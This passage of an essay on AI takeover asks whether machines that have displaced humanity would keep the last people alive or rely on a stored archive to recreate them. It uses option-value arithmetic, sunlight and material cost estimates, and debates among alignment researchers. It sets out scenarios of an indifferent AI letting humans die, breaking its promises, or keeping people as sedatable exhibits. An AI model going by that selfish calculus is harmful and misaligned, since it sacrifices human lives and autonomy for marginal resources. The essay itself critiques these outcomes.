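The length of the wait also matters, because people need food every year. If supporting them takes 0.1 units a year more than maintaining the archive, keeping them alive is the better plan only for waits of up to 350 years.

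### Why it can pay to wait

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a choice with the same structure. A government can develop a wild valley now or wait, and it doesn't yet know how much people will value the valley. If it waits, it can still develop the valley later, but it can't restore the wilderness after developing it. Arrow and Fisher showed that a planner who only compares average costs and benefits will develop too readily, because the comparison leaves out the chance to learn something and act on it. Economists call the value of that chance quasi-option value.

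To apply this to people, imagine first that there is no archive. Keeping people costs 60 units for the next century and 60 for all the time after that, and the machines will know by the end of the century whether they want them. A machine that had to decide now, once and for all, would compare a cost of 120 with an expected benefit of 100 and let people die. But a machine that could decide again after the century would pay the second 60 only if it wanted people, so it could expect to gain

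$$-60 + 0.1\times(1{,}000-60) = 34$$

instead of losing 20. The difference of 54 is the quasi-option value. It comes entirely from the 90 per cent chance that the machines will be able to stop paying, which in this case means letting people die a century later.

With an archive, extinction is no longer completely irreversible, so much of the reason for waiting disappears. On the same figures, the machines could expect a gain of 65 from relying on the archive, minus the cost of maintaining it. They would do better to let people die unless that cost exceeded 31 units. A selfish machine civilisation with a fairly good archive could therefore follow Arrow and Fisher's reasoning correctly and still let humanity go extinct.

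The calculation leaves out a lot. Recreation is slow, so machines that suddenly needed an experienced human engineer would have to wait decades for one to grow up. They also can't learn how reliable the whole process is without trying it.

Most importantly, the formula doesn't count the harm to the people who die. It counts the ten thousand only as a use of resources or as a stock that might prove useful. We could add a number for the harm of letting them die, and a large enough number would favour keeping them alive whatever the other figures were. But if people have a right to be rescued when rescue takes few resources, the machines can't cancel that right by finding a hedge that takes fewer. Even if the formula favours keeping people alive, it gives no reason to keep them happy, because people can be useful without being content.

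### The price of sparing the Earth

The machines' own costs may be tiny. Suppose they surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere, and left a gap so that sunlight could still reach the Earth. The Earth has a radius of about 6,370 kilometres and is about 150 million kilometres from the Sun. It therefore catches a fraction of the Sun's output equal to

$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4\pi d^2} = \left(\frac{6{,}370}{2\times 150{,}000{,}000}\right)^2 \approx 4.5\times 10^{-10}$$

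or about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

People themselves need far less than that. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so the bodies of everyone alive today use roughly 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If the last ten thousand people each used as much energy as an American does now, together they would need about 100 megawatts, a tenth of the output of a large nuclear reactor.

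Turchin makes a similar estimate for materials. He allows ten tonnes of space station per person, or about 100 billion tonnes for all of humanity, and calculates that this is less than one part in 100 billion of the easily available solid matter in the solar system. Ten tonnes is optimistic, since by his own figures the International Space Station weighs 50 tonnes per crew member, and it also gets regular deliveries from Earth. At 50 tonnes each, the share would still be only about one part in 30 billion. He admits that stored data would need even less material, since a few milligrams of advanced computing material could hold all the information about people.

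Keeping people alive could hold the machines back more through delay than through the sunlight or metal it uses. In a comment on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would slow an AI's expansion into space by something like a month. A month is about one part in 120 billion of ten billion years, which fits his estimate that an AI would increase its resources by between a billionth and a trillionth if it killed everyone. That month might matter much more to an AI at war with a rival, because a small lead could decide who won.

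### Why a low price may not save anyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that an AI wouldn't have a reason to keep people alive just because doing so would take few of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he compares an AI that owns the Sun's energy to the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, who has about $170 billion. The Earth's share of the Sun's output is equivalent to $77 of his fortune. Arnault could afford to send a stranger $77, but he won't unless he wants to, and there are far more possible ways to spend $77 than he has money for.

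Trade might not give machines a reason to keep people alive either. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but Yudkowsky points out that this assumes both will go on existing. People stopped feeding most of their working horses once cars could do the job, because a horse's labour was no longer worth the cost of its hay. Similarly, machines might get more from using the Earth's sunlight themselves than from anything people could offer in exchange for it.

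Soares adds that an indifferent AI can take the Earth as well as the asteroids. It might also worry that people who had built one superintelligence could build another. Another commenter on his essay thinks controlling this danger would take few resources, because even several AI guards for every human would use little compared with feeding that human.

These arguments are convincing for machines that have no interest in people. But machines that built an archive must think they might want people back, and even a very weak interest would justify keeping people alive. Suppose that people, if the machines wanted them, would be worth a millionth of everything the machines could get from the Sun's energy, and that recreation works 70 per cent of the time. Ignoring the costs of recreation and the archive, the machines should leave the Earth its sunlight if there is more than about a 1 in 670 chance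 that they will want people.

Christiano argues that when keeping people alive takes so few resources, an AI's slight preferences for or against people will matter more than the resources. He says humanity would spend a trillionth of its income, which he puts at $100 a year, on all sorts of causes that few people feel strongly about. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also says the outcome depends on how many resources it takes to keep humans alive and how motivated the AI is to do it. But Soares thinks an AI with a slight preference for humans might build an optimised imitation of them instead of keeping the existing people alive. An archive would make that easier, because the machines could edit the stored genomes before using them.

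As for what machines should do, the low cost removes their most obvious excuse for letting people die.

### Who would enforce the promise?

Premise 6 of the preservation argument is that recreation will happen when there is reason for it. Suppose the machines promise this to the last people, who cooperate with the scans and blood samples in return. Turchin uses a puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker to ask whether AI would reward the people who built it. In the puzzle, a driver finds a traveller stranded in a desert who can pay her only after they reach town. Once he is safe, he will have no selfish reason to pay, and if the driver foresees this, she may leave him there. The machines' promise has the same weakness, because after the last death they will already have everything that people could give them.

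Stored things are usually used again because somebody asks for them. In 2015, scientists who had fled the war in Syria asked the Svalbard seed vault to return the seeds they had deposited, and they grew new crops from them in Lebanon and Morocco. The vault had kept the seeds in good condition, but the scientists still had to know what was in the boxes and want it back. If humanity were extinct, none of the people who had deposited its archive would be left to ask for it to be used.

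The machines might keep postponing recreation forever without ever deciding against it. In any century, they could reasonably expect better artificial wombs, cheaper energy or a safer climate in the next one. Turchin suggests waiting until matter and computation are cheaper, but their cost could keep falling for thousands of years, and the same reason for waiting would apply throughout.

The machines' purposes might also change before they recreate anyone. In the 1830s Sweden began planting some 300,000 oaks on the island of Visingsö to build ships for its navy. In 1975 foresters told the navy that its trees were ready. Nobody had broken a promise or neglected the trees, but the navy had long since switched to steel.

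An archive is also more likely to be destroyed the longer it goes unopened. If fire, war or carelessness has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it each century, it has a 90 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years but only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000. If the machines also have a 1 per cent chance of opening it each century, the chance that they ever do so is about 50 per cent. If they are ten times less likely to open it each century, that chance falls to about 9 per cent.

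The machines could improve these odds by giving copies of the archive to several independent groups, each with its own land and energy, or by building an automatic nursery that would start on a fixed date unless somebody stopped it. Machines that later changed their minds could still stop the nursery, though. The best safeguard would be living people who could demand that the machines keep their word, but then humanity would not be extinct.

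A promise to recreate people might bind the machines even if nobody could enforce it. Most of us think it is wrong to break a promise to a dying friend, even though she will never find out. The last people could therefore have a claim to have the promise kept, but it would be much weaker than their claim to be kept alive.

### Can possible people claim to be created?

Premise 6 would be easier to defend if the people in the archive had a claim of their own. An argument the philosopher R. M. Hare made in 1975 might support one. He thought we should do for others what we are glad somebody did for us. Most of us are glad our parents had us, so we have some reason to bring other people into existence. A woman made from the archive would probably be glad too, and might say the machines were right to create her.

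But people can be glad to get something nobody owed them. If a stranger leaves me a house, I may be delighted, but I couldn't have complained if he had left it to his nephew. And if the machines never create the woman, there is nobody whose claim they have ignored.

If possible people had a claim to be created, the machines would also have to leave nearly all of those claims unmet, because even one couple has trillions of possible children. Hare accepted that we can't create everyone we have some reason to create, so his argument gives the machines a general reason to make people but gives no particular possible person a right to be created.

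A frozen embryo is a harder case, because it is a particular thing that already exists. People who think an embryo is already a person will say the machines would be abandoning her, but they should also reject the idea that humanity was extinct. Marta, whose brain the machines scanned and preserved, has the strongest claim. She was a person, and she may have agreed to the scan because the machines said they would wake her. If revival would bring back Marta herself, refusing would leave her dead. That gives the machines a reason to revive her, but it doesn't give them a reason to create babies.

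Any people the machines created would have claims on them from the start. A child is entitled to food and affection from whoever decided to create her, even if nobody was obliged to create her.

### Living as exhibits

At a 2017 public debate on bringing back extinct species at the American Museum of Natural History, someone asked whether humans would deserve to be brought back. The science writer Britt Wray reports the answers in Nautilus' *Is Talking About De-Extinction a Moral Hazard?* (2017). The geneticist George Church said he would love to come back, though he wondered about his memories. The ethicist Gregory Kaebnick said that recreated people would "be stuck in the zoo" and would almost certainly be frightened and lonely.

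The same museum once had people in its care. In 1897 the explorer Robert Peary brought six Inughuit from Greenland to New York, where the museum's scientists wanted to study them. Four of them soon died of disease. One was the father of a young boy named Minik. The museum staged a burial to satisfy the boy, but it had kept his father's skeleton. The scientists' curiosity gave them a reason to bring Minik to New York but did little to make them treat him well.

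Machines that recreated people to make use of them would be in a similar position. Chakrabarti suggests that a machine could show human creativity to aliens as an "exquisite ornament". Soares thinks an AI might plausibly sell stored brain-states to alien trading partners. Machines could also treat people this way if humanity never went extinct. In the counter-letter's plan, a few thousand humans would live in a space habitat, where the machines could sedate them or turn off the life support if they caused trouble.

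Wray adds that the recreated people might have no suitable place to live. She gives the example of the Yangtze river dolphin, which scientists declared extinct in 2006 after pollution and heavy fishing ruined its home. A recreated dolphin would soon die in the same river. If people had died out because of a nuclear war or a ruined climate, the recreated people might have to live indoors, "extinct in the wild" like some zoo animals. The machines in the opening example have spare land, so they could avoid this.

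Recreated people would be less like exhibits if there were enough of them to form a society and they could run it themselves. They would need land that the machines couldn't take back, and the freedom to have children without permission and to refuse whatever job the machines had made them for. Turchin proposes that a world run by AI should at least be one that most people now living would agree was good. The machines could apply a version of this standard by asking the last ten thousand people to write down the terms on which they would want anyone to be recreated.

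Under such terms, relying on the archive would save the machines fewer resources. A recreated population that they treated properly would need about as much land and energy as the same number of people had needed before the extinction. The machines would save only what people would have used during the gap, and they would need additional resources for the nursery.

### Insurance or licence?

Many conservationists think that de-extinction creates what economists call moral hazard. If people believe that scientists can bring a species back later, they may do less to save it now, just as a cyclist who has insured her bicycle against theft may stop locking it. Wray interviewed conservation biologists for a book on de-extinction and found that an overwhelming majority were worried about this. In 2017 the biologist Claudio Campagna and colleagues argued that even talking about de-extinction does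 harm, because it makes extinction sound reversible and so less serious.

The biologists' worry is a prediction, and the evidence for moral hazard is mixed. During the twentieth century the United States dammed much of the Columbia River and built hatcheries to replace the salmon that could no longer reach their spawning grounds. The biologist Jim Lichatowich argues that faith in hatcheries made it easier for people to accept the damage to the rivers. Many wild salmon runs died out. But Christine Merk and colleagues found no such effect in a German experiment in 2016. People who were told about a plan to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere bought slightly more carbon offsets than people who had not heard of it.

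Conservationists who freeze cells and seeds have a good reply to Campagna. The San Diego Zoo has frozen animal cells since the 1970s, long before anyone could clone a mammal from an adult cell. In 1988 it stored cells from Willa, a black-footed ferret. Apart from her clones and their descendants, all black-footed ferrets alive today descend from seven other animals. Scientists cloned Willa in 2020, and in 2024 another of her clones had healthy young with a living male, which restored some of the species' lost genetic variety. If the zoo had refused to freeze cells for fear of encouraging complacency, that variety would have been lost permanently.

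Willa's cells were useful because other ferrets were still alive. A domestic ferret carried the clone, and a male black-footed ferret was available to mate with the clone later. The zoo used the archive to strengthen a population that people were also protecting in the wild, whereas the dam builders offered the hatcheries as a substitute for a living river.

A human archive could serve either purpose. It is insurance if the machines go on protecting people just as carefully as they would without it. It becomes a licence if they protect people less because they have it. Insurance can make sense even for selfish machines. In the numerical example, if there were a 5 per cent chance that an accident would wipe out the living population, an archive would be worth adding as long as it cost less than

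$$0.1\times 0.05\times(0.7\times 1{,}000-50) = 3.25$$

units. The machines would then pay for both the people and the archive.

We could tell the two apart by watching what the machines did when the archive improved. In the example, raising the chance of successful recreation from 70 to 99 per cent cuts the resources the machines should use to keep people alive from 35 units to 6. If machines treat the archive as a licence to let people die, every advance in artificial wombs puts living people in more danger. These machines would also be tempted to overestimate their chance of recreating people, because a higher estimate would let them stop supporting people sooner.

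If the machines wanted the archive only as insurance against extinction, they could let people control it and publish every failed test. They could also use it to help the living, by offering infertile couples among the ten thousand the treatment and embryos reserved for use after extinction.
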